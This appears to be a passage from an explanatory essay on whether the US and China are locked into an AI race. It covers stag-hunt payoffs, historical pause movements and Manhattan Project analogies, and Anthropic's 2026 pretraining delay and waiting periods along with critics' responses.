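Racing is better than waiting if the rival races (35 against 20), but waiting is better if the rival waits (67.5 against 50). Racing together and waiting together are both stable, because neither country gains by changing its choice alone. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but must settle for hares if they do not trust one another.

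A country that is unsure about its rival has to weigh both columns. If p is the chance that the rival waits, waiting is the better choice when:

67.5p + 20(1 − p) > 50p + 35(1 − p)

This is true when p is above about 0.46, so in this example the country should wait if it thinks its rival is about as likely to wait as to race.

The answer depends on the values assumed. If the country values a future led by its rival at less than about 11, racing is better even when the rival waits, and the situation becomes a prisoner's dilemma. If it believes the risk of extinction is only 5 percent whatever happens, racing against a rival that waits is worth 95, while waiting together and racing together are each worth about 71, so it would have no reason to want an agreement.

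Governments have badly misjudged their rivals before. The United States built the atomic bomb largely because it feared a German project that had already fallen far behind, and many Soviet officials assumed the Americans had only pretended to give up biological weapons. Better intelligence about Chinese and American AI projects could therefore make a pause more likely even before any treaty.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) presents a fuller model, in which a country that races accepts a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. In the model, racing is most tempting when the two countries are almost level, because cutting corners is then most likely to decide the winner. A pause is easier to sustain when the winner gains less, or when neither country is sure it can build superintelligence. In some of its scenarios, the leader pauses for fear of catastrophe and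 a less cautious rival tries to overtake it.

This is discouraging for the United States and China. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage in which Amodei says American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Roussel and colleagues think a moratorium is becoming more plausible because fear of losing control is spreading. They cite a poll in which 64 percent of Americans wanted nobody to develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. The poll is weak evidence of what either government believes, and two of the authors work with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition.

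### Asilomar, the Freeze and the Manhattan Project as models

The Future of Life Institute has drawn on the biologists' example. In 2017 it held a conference on AI at Asilomar, and its 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI training cited the principles adopted there. The letter also pointed out that society had paused other dangerous technologies. More than 30,000 people signed it, but no leading laboratory stopped training.

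In 1974, by contrast, the signatories included the scientists who led the field, few laboratories could do the experiments, and no industry yet depended on them. Elon Musk signed the 2023 letter and started an AI company the same year. Scher and colleagues report that he has indicated he joined the race because it would happen without him. A moral appeal is much weaker when its signatories expect their competitors to carry on.

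The Nuclear Freeze is another model for campaigners who hope for a mass movement. It suits AI better in one way, because it called on two roughly equal rivals to stop at the same time. The campaign never won a general freeze, but groups that grew out of it helped pass the 1992 law against American nuclear tests. Campaigners for an AI pause might also fail to win a general halt but later help pass a narrower law, such as a limit on the largest training runs. However, the Freeze movement got that far only after a decade, and after the Cold War had ended.

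In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) argues that nuclear comparisons are misdirecting AI policy. In 2024 a US congressional commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to race to advanced AI, and in 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Gibbons finds the comparison useful as a warning about giving individuals too much power, since one president can launch nuclear weapons and the head of one company can decide to release a powerful model. But a released model can also do harm through the choices of millions of users, which nuclear weapons cannot. A crash programme for alignment would also lack the clear, immediate test of success that Los Alamos had when it detonated a bomb in the New Mexico desert.

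### What companies and governments have done

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI. The signatories wanted the option to buy time but did not call for an immediate pause. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* reports that Anthropic endorsed the statement and Amodei signed it. The AI Futures Project went further that month and proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

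Governments have taken smaller steps. Amodei writes that the White House has arranged a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and that its Accord on Super Intelligence recommends measures similar to his proposal for embedded evaluators. Anthropic has voluntarily begun working with such evaluators.

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. The company wanted to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and no particular incident prompted the delay. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from advancing its models to alignment and other safety projects. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research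 that improves later ones.

Amodei considers six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because other research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The waiting periods would have more effect if companies kept to them as AI took over its own development. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the same model to estimate the effect on superintelligence.

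| Wait before using each new model for AI research | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days for a 60-day wait |

The delays are short because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly weaker. Even the longer wait would be much shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei thinks could greatly reduce the risk. These estimates come from a single model with wide uncertainty, so their agreement doesn't independently confirm them. They also measure only time, and six weeks of better security could still prevent a theft.

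Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he likens Amodei's proposals to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 when the driver needs to stop.

Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing. One-sided pauses have a mixed record. The Soviet halt to nuclear tests in 1958 helped lead to a shared moratorium, but the United States kept testing when Gorbachev halted Soviet tests in 1985. The United States could lose part of its lead during a reversible pause, but the loss would be limited.

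Other critics object to companies setting their own pace. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that Anthropic encourages competitors to copy its safety practices but also to race towards superintelligence. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) says that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf replies that those supervisors are there because governments require them. Karpf adds that evaluators who earn a fraction of what Anthropic's employees do may end up applying for jobs there. He fears a repeat of Enron, the energy company whose auditor, Arthur Andersen, failed to act as an independent check.

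A self-interested proposal can still be a good one. DuPont supported international limits on CFCs partly because it feared losing business to European competitors, and the limits worked. But governments made those limits binding and later tightened them far beyond what DuPont had first accepted. Anthropic can still end its waiting period whenever it chooses.
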